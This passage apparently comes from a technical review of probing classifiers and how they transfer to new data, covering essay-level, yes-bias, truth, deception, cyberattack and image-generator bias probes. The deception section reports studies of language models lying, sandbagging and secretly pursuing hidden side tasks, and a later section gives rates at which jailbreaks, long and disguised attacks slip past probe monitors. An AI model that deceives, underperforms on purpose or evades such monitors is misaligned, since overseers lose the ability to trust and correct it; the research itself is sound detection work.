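The baseline's score also fell by about a quarter, from 0.446 to 0.336, although it had no access to topics. Word length differs between languages, so the baseline may have a mild version of the same problem. The test itself may also have become harder.

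One possible explanation is the range of levels in each test. The ordinary test seems to have pooled essays from all the collections, while the stricter test scored each collection separately. The same errors give a lower QWK when the true levels are close together. For example, if a probe's predictions equalled the true level plus random errors with a variance of 0.8, its QWK would be about 0.75 on the pooled essays but 0.45 on the Italian ones, 96% of which are at A2 or B1. Albatarni and Elsayed also found, in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, that class imbalance and the range of scores can make QWK misleading.

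Grading is another possible explanation. In PEAPL2, the label is the level of the course, so a weak essay by a student in a B2 course still counts as B2. If one institution's B1 is another's B2, even a perfect probe will disagree with the new grades. In the example with four essays, a probe that ranked them perfectly but placed each one level too high would have a QWK of only 0.5. A rank correlation would ignore this shift, so it would have been a useful second measure. The reliability of the grades matters too. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested a scorer of French essays on a second collection with more reliable grades. The scorer did worse there at the A levels and much better at all the others.

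An older study suggests that a change of language alone need not reduce accuracy so much. In *Experiments with Universal CEFR Classification*, Vajjala and Rama (2018) used only the MERLIN essays, which come from one project with a shared approach to grading. They trained a classifier on the German essays, using patterns of grammar instead of activations. Its weighted F1, an average over the levels that gives common ones more weight, was 0.758 on Italian and 0.653 on Czech, compared with 0.837 and 0.734 for the best classifiers trained on those languages. Bestgen's later study, *Reproducing Monolingual, Multilingual and Cross-Lingual CEFR Predictions*, found that parts of the code did not match the published description, but confirmed that prediction across languages was possible.

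Changing the topic alone also seems to have a limited effect on performance. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on essays answering seven questions and tested them on essays answering an eighth, all by similar American students. The average QWK was 0.654 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers used the test set to choose the best of the model's many attention heads (parallel components within each layer), so this figure is too high. Still, the probes transferred far better than those for the nine collections.

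Language, topic and grading probably all contribute, but the published averages don't show how much each one matters. Results for the nine individual collections could help to separate them. When the probes are tested on the Czech essays, the training data still include two other languages from the MERLIN project, whereas when they are tested on PEAPL2, the training data still include Portuguese, but with levels from a different source. If grading were the main problem, the probes should do better on Czech than on PEAPL2, other things being equal. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan don't discuss this comparison.

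The problem also arises without activations. Stearns, McCrae and Gaillat (2026), in *Cross-Corpus CEFR Classification through Artificial Learners Perplexities*, predicted proficiency levels from how improbable a learner's word choices were under various language models. Their typical error was 0.71 levels on one new collection and 1.44 on another. Training on most of the second collection reduced that error to 0.87. Using a proficiency probe on new learners will therefore probably require some graded essays from those learners first.

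### A tendency to answer yes

The second attribute is a habit of the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of opposite questions, where the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times, with plausible-looking reasoning each time.

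The questions came from 29 data sets, each comparing one property of one kind of thing, such as the length of books. Each data set had two templates, one asking whether the first item was greater than the second and one asking whether it was less. Yes was the right answer to half the questions in every template, so an unbiased model should say yes about half the time. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct said yes more often than that on some templates and less often on others. The share of yes answers on a template is its bias rate, which Arcuschin and colleagues tried to predict from the model's activations before it started reasoning.

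They trained linear probes on activations from the prompt. The target for each question was the share of yes answers across its whole template, so the probes were not trained to predict answers to individual questions. They held out one data set at a time, with both its templates, so that a probe could not learn how often the model answers yes to "longer than" questions about books and reuse that for the "shorter than" questions.

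They measured the errors with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual share of yes answers, ŷ the predicted share and ȳ the average share. If three templates have shares of 40%, 50% and 60%, and a probe predicts 45%, 50% and 55%, the FVU is (25 + 0 + 25) / (100 + 0 + 100) = 0.25. Perfect predictions give 0, always predicting the average gives 1, and a bad probe can score above 1.

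The best probe, at layer 44, had an FVU of 32.99%, so its typical error was about 57% (the square root of 0.33) of the standard deviation of the real shares. If that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the typical error would be nearly 6 points. An error of that size would be small enough for the probe to pick out strongly biased templates, but too large for it to replace counting the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag templates so that someone can reword them.

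The result would probably be worse on really new questions. Arcuschin and colleagues tried many layers and 11 positions in the prompt, and the 32.99% is the best result, from a single random seed. Also, 18 of the 29 data sets contain questions about whether one place is north, south, east or west of another. When the test set covers the latitude of American cities, the training set still includes questions about the latitude of American counties, colleges and postcodes. A probe could do well by recognising a latitude question and predicting the usual leaning on such questions. A text-only baseline could probably do some of this too, but the study doesn't include one.

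The position of the best probe makes this worry more serious. It read the activations at a colon, and the published prompt has only one, apart from any in the questions themselves. That colon comes after the name of the topic and before the question. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations there can't contain anything about the question. If the probe read that colon, it predicted the leaning from the topic alone, and it could not have distinguished the two templates of a data set unless their descriptions of the topic differed. The prediction would still be real, since the leaning does vary with the topic, but it would be weak evidence that the model has a general representation of "I am about to say yes".

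### The steering test nobody has run

Arcuschin and colleagues proposed, but did not run, a causal test that steers the activations along or against the probe's direction to see whether the share of yes answers and the number of contradictory pairs change.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar test for single answers. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for yes and no answers, taken just before the model began to reason. On three of four tasks, it usually predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. The exception was logical deduction, where the models benefited most from reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in unrelated directions of the same length. One steered model's output justified its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is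 a basketball player. But the unrelated directions also flipped up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if steering had reduced the model to guessing.

So a direction that pushes a model towards yes seems to exist before the reasoning starts. That doesn't show that differences along it explain why Llama leans towards yes on some templates and no on others. To test that, researchers could steer each template against its predicted leaning. If the direction is responsible, the share of yes answers should move towards half, and the model should contradict itself less often. Researchers would also need to steer with random directions of the same length for comparison, because a model that guesses also says yes half the time.

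A failure with the probe's own direction would be hard to interpret, because the model might still use a nearby one. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference between group averages as the best directions for probing were. For the yes bias, researchers should therefore also try the difference between the average activations for yes-leaning and no-leaning templates.

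### Which transferred better?

The two scores use different scales, but one can be roughly converted to the other. If a probe's predictions are right on average and no more spread out than its accuracy justifies, then QWK = 2(1 − FVU) / (2 − FVU). The yes-bias probe's FVU of 0.33 corresponds to a QWK of about 0.80. The essay probes' average QWK of 0.379 corresponds to an FVU of about 0.77, and their best QWK of 0.520 to about 0.65. The yes-bias probe, tested on data sets left out of its training, therefore did much better than the essay probes.

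The probe for a tendency to answer yes also had an easier test. Leaving out a set of yes-or-no questions changed the topic, often only slightly, but kept the language and the form of the question, while leaving out a collection of essays usually meant a new language, as well as new tasks, writers and graders. The labels were more consistent too, because Arcuschin and colleagues counted the same model's answers in the same way for every template, whereas an essay graded B1 in one collection may be graded B2 in another.

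A fairer comparison would hold out all 18 data sets about locations at once and train the yes-bias probe on the remaining 11, which cover things like film release dates and people's ages at death. The probe would then have to predict the model's bias toward yes on a kind of question that wasn't in its training data.

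## Probes for correct answers and for deception, tested on new tasks

The essay probes in the previous section needed graded essays from each new group of learners. A lie detector can't depend on new labelled examples, because nobody can collect them for every kind of lie in advance. Researchers therefore hope that language models represent truth along one direction in their activations, whatever the text is about. If so, a probe trained on simple facts could also catch a wrong medical answer or a false claim about a share purchase.

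### Early evidence for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained linear probes in three Llama 2 models to tell true statements from false ones. The short statements said which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. They trained the probes on one kind of statement and tested them on the others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

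True statements are usually also more probable text, so a probe could succeed by reading probability. But a false negated statement can be more probable than a true one. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the largest model assigns the highest probability to "France". Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones, so the truth probes must read something other than probability.

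They also used steering to check whether the model relies on the direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they shifted activations by the difference between the averages for true and false statements about cities, including negated statements. This moved the model's verdicts on the Spanish words 85% of the way from false to true and 97% of the way from true to false. Using the direction from logistic regression instead moved them only 33% and 52% of the way.

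Probes can also fail on negated statements. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" can detect whether the two names go together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements to the training data improved probes' performance on other negated statements.

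*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a truth direction might form. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model can predict the next words of a text better by tracking whether the text has been true so far. The paper's one-layer network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a line.

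### Seven tasks with different directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether linear probes could predict if a model's own answer to a question was correct. This is harder than checking a simple fact that the model has probably learned, such as whether Paris is in France. The study used seven question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD for general knowledge, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for mathematics. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model marked the answers, and the probes read the activations at the end of each answer.

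Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked fairly well on questions from the other two. Probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly failed on other tasks, and probes trained on other tasks failed on those two subjects. Azizian and colleagues also found that the probes' directions differed. They compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, and they trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, to count how many positions in the activations two probes both used. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones.

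| Comparison of two probes (Qwen 2.5 7B) | Most pairs of tasks | TriviaQA and Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | Below 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
| Overlap of positions used by sparse probes | Below 15% | Above 30% |

Across pairs of tasks, similarity correlated with successful transfer at 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

Training on six tasks and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem, nor did replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks. Azizian and colleagues also tried to stop probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious way of setting the cut-off lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then recognised only 24% of correct answers.

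These failures would matter to anyone deploying such a probe. Azizian and colleagues also conclude that models have several "geometries of truth" that nobody can reconcile, but the evidence for that is weaker. Their probes read the last layer or the one three quarters of the way through, whereas the negation problem disappeared in middle layers. A wrong answer also differs from a statement the model knows to be false. A model that makes an arithmetic error may have no internal sign of it, so a probe could only look for signs that the question was hard.

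### What low similarity proves

Two probes can have very different weights and still give almost the same scores. Suppose an activation has two entries, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine similarity of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second entry hardly varies.

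Real activations are similarly lopsided. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, in a space of 8,192. They therefore weight the comparison by how activations vary in the test data:

similarity = (u·Σv) / √((u·Σu)(v·Σv))

Here u and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between data sets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe whose scores agree with those of a good probe for the test set will rank the examples in much the same way. Because the measure requires a probe trained on the new task, researchers can use it to explain a failure but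 not to predict one before they have labels for that task.

Similarly, the small overlap between sparse probes is only weak evidence that they read different information. Sparse training selects arbitrarily among correlated features, so two probes may read the same information from different positions. It would help to know how much two sparse probes overlap when trained on different halves of one task.

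So low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two probes read different things. The failed transfer is better evidence, since it shows that their scores differ on the new task. But the model may still have a general representation of truth that both probes missed.

### No general representation, or the wrong training data?

A truth probe can fail on a new task because the model represents truth separately for each kind of task, in which case no training data would produce a probe that works on every task. It can also fail when the model has a general representation of truth, if the training data let the probe score well by detecting something else, such as whether two names go together. Better training data should fix this second problem. Either explanation could also apply when a gender probe for an image generator works on explicit prompts but not on neutral ones.

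Ying and colleagues argue that their results at least partly support the second explanation. They trained a separate probe in Llama 3.3 70B on each of five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes did little better than chance, with AUCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user, or when instructions to be dishonest made a true statement the unexpected one. A single probe trained on all the data sets did well on all of them.

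However, that probe might just combine several specific directions. Suppose one feature marks truth in history and another marks it in mathematics. A probe that adds the two will work on both subjects but not on chemistry. Azizian and colleagues found that summing the weights of their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, and both performed nearly as well as the separate probes. A probe's success on the tasks it was trained on therefore can't establish that a representation is general.

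A better experiment has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the new task itself. If it fails on held-out examples, that layer may not contain the information in a form the probe can read.
2. Train other probes on a growing number of different tasks, always leaving out the new one, and balance any correlated features that can be named.
3. Compare their accuracy on the new task with that of the probe from step 1.

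If the gap closes as the probe is trained on more tasks, the model has a representation that covers the new task, and the earlier training data was not enough to identify it. A general representation becomes less likely if the gap stays large however many tasks are added, though one might still exist in another layer or in a nonlinear form.

Azizian and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with six training tasks, and the gap stayed large. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets transferred well. So six tasks may have been too few, although the two studies also used different tasks.

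A model may well have both general and specific directions. Ying and colleagues extracted directions that worked on all their data sets, the first with accuracies between 85% and 100%. After removing these, they found others that worked on one data set but were close to chance on the rest. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction made them slightly less likely. So the general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods even if the model doesn't use it to choose its answers.

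### Selecting components for deception detection

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to find the right direction using only one training set. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unseen data.) They trained on 231 responses from Llama 3.1 8B in role-play scenarios where it could lie. The test sets covered a trader reporting on a deal based on inside information, the trader being asked to confirm that it had used none, and a model deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

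They first reduced the training activations to their top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes trained on each test set using these components reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, so the components retained the information needed for detection. But an ordinary probe trained on role-play reached only 0.706 on the trader's reports and 0.606 on sandbagging.

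Yoo and Skapars then searched for components that transfer. At each step, they added the component that most improved the AUC on part of the test set, while still fitting the probe's weights on role-play data alone. On average, 8 to 15 components were enough for these probes to nearly match probes trained on the test sets. Probes did much worse on the two harder test sets when they used the components with the largest variance or the ones that the role-play probe weighted most. They conclude that a probe transfers if it is restricted to components that encode the contrast abstractly, and fails if it can use the surface features of its training data.

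This search needs labels from the new task, so Yoo and Skapars replaced it with a language model's judgement. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It gave 6 out of 10 to a contrast between denying something and giving details, and 3 to one between talk of medical leave and talk of project status. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 on two separate runs.

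| Test set | All activations | 19 components chosen by GPT-5-mini | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The judge's selection closed 78% of the gap on the reports and 25% on sandbagging. The ordinary probe already reached 0.874 on the trader's confirmations, which left little room for improvement.

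The search with test labels doesn't prove that deception has one general representation. When Yoo and Skapars ran it on each full test set, the two insider-trading sets shared none of the chosen components, so the search may have adapted to each set. They could check this by choosing components on one test set and testing the probe on another. The judge's selection is better evidence because the judge chose 19 components without test labels, and those same components improved all three results. But Yoo and Skapars didn't compare them with random sets of 19, and they used only one model and one small training set.

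### Changing the instructions, the labels and the amount of data

How well a deception probe works on new data can depend more on the instructions used to create its training data than on the facts in that data. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether a factual statement followed an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC on new deception data, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer.

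Across ten test sets, the standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each test set gave 0.797, but that overstates performance because the choice was based on the test results. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the poor transfer to those nine wasn't due to information missing from the activations.

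Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, changed the labels instead. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to tell whether the added word was right. If the answer is that Canberra is Australia's capital, "True" gets the label 1 and "False" gets 0. If the answer is Sydney, the labels are reversed. Every answer appears equally often with each label, so its length or style alone no longer predicts the label.

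The probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares this method with nonlinear probes trained in the usual way to predict whether the answer is correct. The linear probes use linear discriminant analysis, which takes the difference between the groups' average activations and corrects it for how the activations vary.

| Model | Test set | Usual labels, nonlinear | New labels, nonlinear | New labels, linear |
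|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 | 0.703 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.643 |
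| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 | 0.595 |

On Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better on TriviaQA and worse on the unseen sets. We would expect this if those labels let the probes use cues specific to TriviaQA. But the two kinds of probe also read activations at different words, which may explain some of the difference.

The new labels don't remove every shortcut, because a nonlinear probe can combine the added word with a feature of the answer. If 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong, a probe can score 70% by accepting "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their results from linear probes are less vulnerable, because a weighted sum of activations can't make that combination unless the model has already computed it. Bhandari and colleagues also claim to have ruled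 out the explanation that models lack a transferable representation. Their results support this only for factual questions, where Azizian and colleagues also found the best transfer.

More training data also helps. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 153,000 of their 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant had knowingly said something false. They tested the probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a second task while doing the user's work. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". The best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions.

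The AUC was still rising at the full 153,000 examples. Every smaller sample contained equal numbers from all 28 groups of data, so the rise came from more examples rather than more kinds of deception. On one benchmark, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically about a hidden side task to avoid false alarms, which requires knowing roughly what to look for. Probe design sometimes mattered too. On Kimi K3, one of the largest models, probes that combined many layers and words reached 0.98, while linear probes reached 0.89.

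Lies that a model has learned in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and to deny it when asked. The median balanced accuracy of three detectors, two of them probes, fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own, and got AUCs above 0.90 on five of the eight, though AUCs aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracies. Comparing the model's probabilities for admitting and denying the lie did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

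The choice of cut-off can also cause large errors. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how an earlier deception study set its cut-off. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### Long prompts and other shifts in Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes against each of several changes in input. The largest failure was on long prompts, and it happened because the probe averaged its scores across all the words. Suppose ten words of a request for help with a cyberattack score 5 each, and every other word scores −1. In a prompt of 20 words the average is 2, but in one of 1,000 words it is −0.94, so the probe misses the request even though it scored those ten words correctly.

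The probe selected for further tests takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table shows the share of attacks each classifier missed. The first three probes had no long prompts in their training data.

| Classifier | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks spread over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks disguised by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
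| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

(An attention probe learns which words to weight most, and jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

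The selected probe handled long prompts almost as well as one trained on them, and it raised false alarms on only 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. In this case, the activations already contained the necessary information, and a better way of combining the scores was enough.

Attacks spread over several turns remained difficult to detect, although the training data included some. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many of them as the selected probe. It also did better than the probe on disguised attacks, but still missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

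## Probes for gender, age and race inside image generators

People in generated pictures have no gender, age or race beyond what viewers see in them. A probe for these attributes can therefore only be checked against a judgement of the picture, usually one made by another classifier, whereas a lie detector can be checked against facts. The probe also has to make its prediction while the picture is still partly noise.

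### How a diffusion model turns noise into a picture

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix a picture x₀ with random noise ε and have a network predict the noise from the mixture:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As t rises, aₜ falls from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise). To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the remaining noise and the program removes part of it. A typical run takes 20 to 50 steps.

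Most of the studies below use Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose network is a U-Net. The first half of the network shrinks the picture to an increasingly coarse grid, with more numbers for each cell, and the second half enlarges it again. The grid is coarsest in the middle block, where each cell covers a large part of the picture, so this block is a natural place to look for properties of a whole face. Researchers usually fit separate probe weights for each step because the block processes almost pure noise at the start of a run and an almost finished face at the end.

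### Linear heads on the middle block

Parihar and colleagues trained such probes, which they call heads, for gender, race and eyeglasses, starting from real photographs of celebrities. For gender and race, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare each photograph with "a male" or "a black person". They kept the 1,000 best matches and the 1,000 worst. Then they ran the generator in reverse to turn each photograph into noise, and saved the middle block's activations at every step.

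The linear heads averaged 92.1% test accuracy over 50 steps, compared with 95.2% for a small neural network. Even with 500 training examples, a gender head was over 90% accurate at most steps. If the test photographs went through the same filter, these figures overstate the heads' accuracy, because the filter removed the faces hardest to classify. Each head had roughly 33,000 weights per class at each step, far more than its 2,000 training examples, so it could probably separate the training data perfectly. The margin argument applies in that case, although the training may have been too short for the weights to drift far.

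The heads were meant to balance the generator's output. At each step, a head estimates the shares of men and women in a batch of unfinished pictures, and the method adjusts the activations to bring this estimate closer to a target, such as half and half. It mostly changes pictures near the head's boundary, since these are the easiest to change, but the filter left this kind of face out of the training data.

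Parihar and colleagues measured the result with the fairness discrepancy (FD), the distance between the groups' measured shares and the target shares. For two groups and an even target, this is

FD = √2 · |p − 0.5|

where p is one group's share. A balanced set scores 0, and a set with only men or only women scores 0.707.

On Stable Diffusion, heads trained on the celebrity photographs did not work for guidance. Parihar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those photographs and the generator's own pictures. They trained a new gender head on 10,000 pictures generated from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". With this head, the FD for doctors fell from 0.355 to 0.015, which means the larger group's share fell from about 75% to 51%. For firefighters, the FD fell from 0.235 to 0.093, and the larger group's share from about 67% to 57%.

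Parihar and colleagues' method did less well in a later comparison. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it on doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, using the gender head that Parihar and colleagues had released. The average FD fell only from 0.564 to 0.222, a value equivalent to a split of about 66% to 34%.

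### What a gender head responds to

Shi and colleagues wanted to change gender without disturbing the rest of the picture. Their method, DiffLens, uses a sparse autoencoder to break the middle block's activations into thousands of features, of which only 32 are active at a time. To find the features that matter most to a linear head like those of Parihar and colleagues, it raises the features from a baseline to their actual values in small steps and adds up how strongly the head's output responds to each one. It then strengthens the top 30 features for the chosen group.

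For Stable Diffusion, the heads were trained on 1,000 pictures per class, made from explicit prompts such as "a male old Indian person". Their accuracy rose as the picture became clearer. DiffLens reduced the average FD for the four occupations to 0.046 for gender and from 0.752 to 0.049 for age, but only from 0.558 to 0.401 for race.

Shi and colleagues inspected the pictures that individual features changed and found that the "gender" features included short hair, a moustache and a face turned to the side. The side pose was also an age feature, apparently because it is common in pictures of older men. The researchers describe gender as a compound concept made up of several such features.

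It is unclear whether a head that responds to short hair is detecting gender or a correlated feature. When a person exists only in a picture, perceived gender has to come from visible signs, such as hair or, fairly directly, a moustache. The direction a person faces is much harder to defend as a sign of gender, and a head that relies on it will probably make more mistakes on men who look straight at the camera. A test could use pictures of women with short hair and pictures of men facing the camera, and report the class accuracy for each group.

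### Choices that the prompt leaves open

*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the layers in which Stable Diffusion determines details that the prompt leaves open. It starts from neutral prompts, which contain no word like "woman" for a probe to detect.

They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and saved every layer's activations at every step. CLIP labelled the finished pictures, and they then trained a logistic regression probe for each combination of layer and step, using about 3,000 pictures. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions, which keeps the number of weights manageable but discards information about where things appear in the picture.

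Zaleska and colleagues mainly compared self-attention layers, where each part of the picture takes in information from the other parts, with cross-attention layers, where it takes in information from the words of the prompt. Probes on self-attention layers were generally more accurate at predicting gender, and probes on both kinds of layer were most accurate around the middle block. The researchers suggest that the random noise contains weak hints, such as a hairstyle in one place and lipstick in another, and that self-attention combines them into a consistent person.

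The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A cross-attention layer's own output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the prompt. Two pictures generated from the same neutral prompt share these vectors, so only the weights can differ. If the probes read this output before the network adds it to the rest of the activations, much less information was available to them, however much cross-attention affects the final choice.

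Zaleska and colleagues tested the layers' influence more directly by steering the model. They used the probes' weights as directions and added them to the activations of a few layers where the probes were accurate. They started after the first 15 steps because probes on earlier steps did little better than guessing. For each batch, they chose the target group at random. They also tried fine-tuning, which permanently changes the weights of the selected layers. The table gives the average FD for the same four occupations as in the DiffLens study.

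| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, the first three figures mean splits of about 90% to 10%, 76% to 24%, and 56% to 44%. Steering was clearly most effective after self-attention, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret unless the added vector is equally large relative to the activations in both kinds of layer. With fine-tuning, by contrast, self-attention was better for gender but worse for age and race.

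Zaleska and colleagues overstate the role of self-attention for occupations when they call it the true locus of these decisions. The noise may determine whether a particular doctor looks like a man or a woman, but it can't explain why most generated doctors look like men and most generated nurses look like women. That difference has to come from the words "doctor" and "nurse", which influence the picture through cross-attention.

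The probes were nevertheless a good guide to which layers to steer. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Zaleska and colleagues steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 layers with the most accurate probes succeeded in 83% of pictures, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 layers succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. Probes were a worse guide for stereotypes in language models, where the layers with the best probes were far from those with the most influence.

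### Do neutral and explicit prompts produce the same activations?

Zaleska and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish pictures whose prompt left an attribute unspecified from pictures whose prompt specified it. For example, one group contained pictures generated from "a photo of a person" that CLIP had classified as showing men, and the other contained pictures generated from "a photo of a man". Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

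| Explicit prompt | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a man" | 70.4% | 62.1% |
| "a photo of a woman" | 73.4% | 70.5% |
| "a photo of an older person" | 84.2% | 68.6% |
| "a photo of a younger person" | 82.9% | 88.9% |
| "a photo of a dark hair person" | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| "a photo of a light hair person" | 88.8% | 80.4% |
| "a photo of a happy person" | 80.4% | 79.3% |
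| "a photo of a sad person" | 73.7% | 56.8% |

The activations therefore differ, but only slightly for men and sad people. If the word "man" had a strong, simple effect on these activations, a linear probe should have scored far above 62%.

Zaleska and colleagues conclude that the model makes its own choices by a different mechanism from the one it uses to follow explicit instructions. But the probes could also succeed by detecting other differences between the pictures, because naming a gender can change age and posture too. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, changing only "man" to "woman" in the prompt. Across 20 occupations and four generators, the women looked younger than the men in 79 of 80 combinations, with average gaps of 1.8 to 9.1 years. The men were more often doing the job, while the women were more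 often posing or idle.

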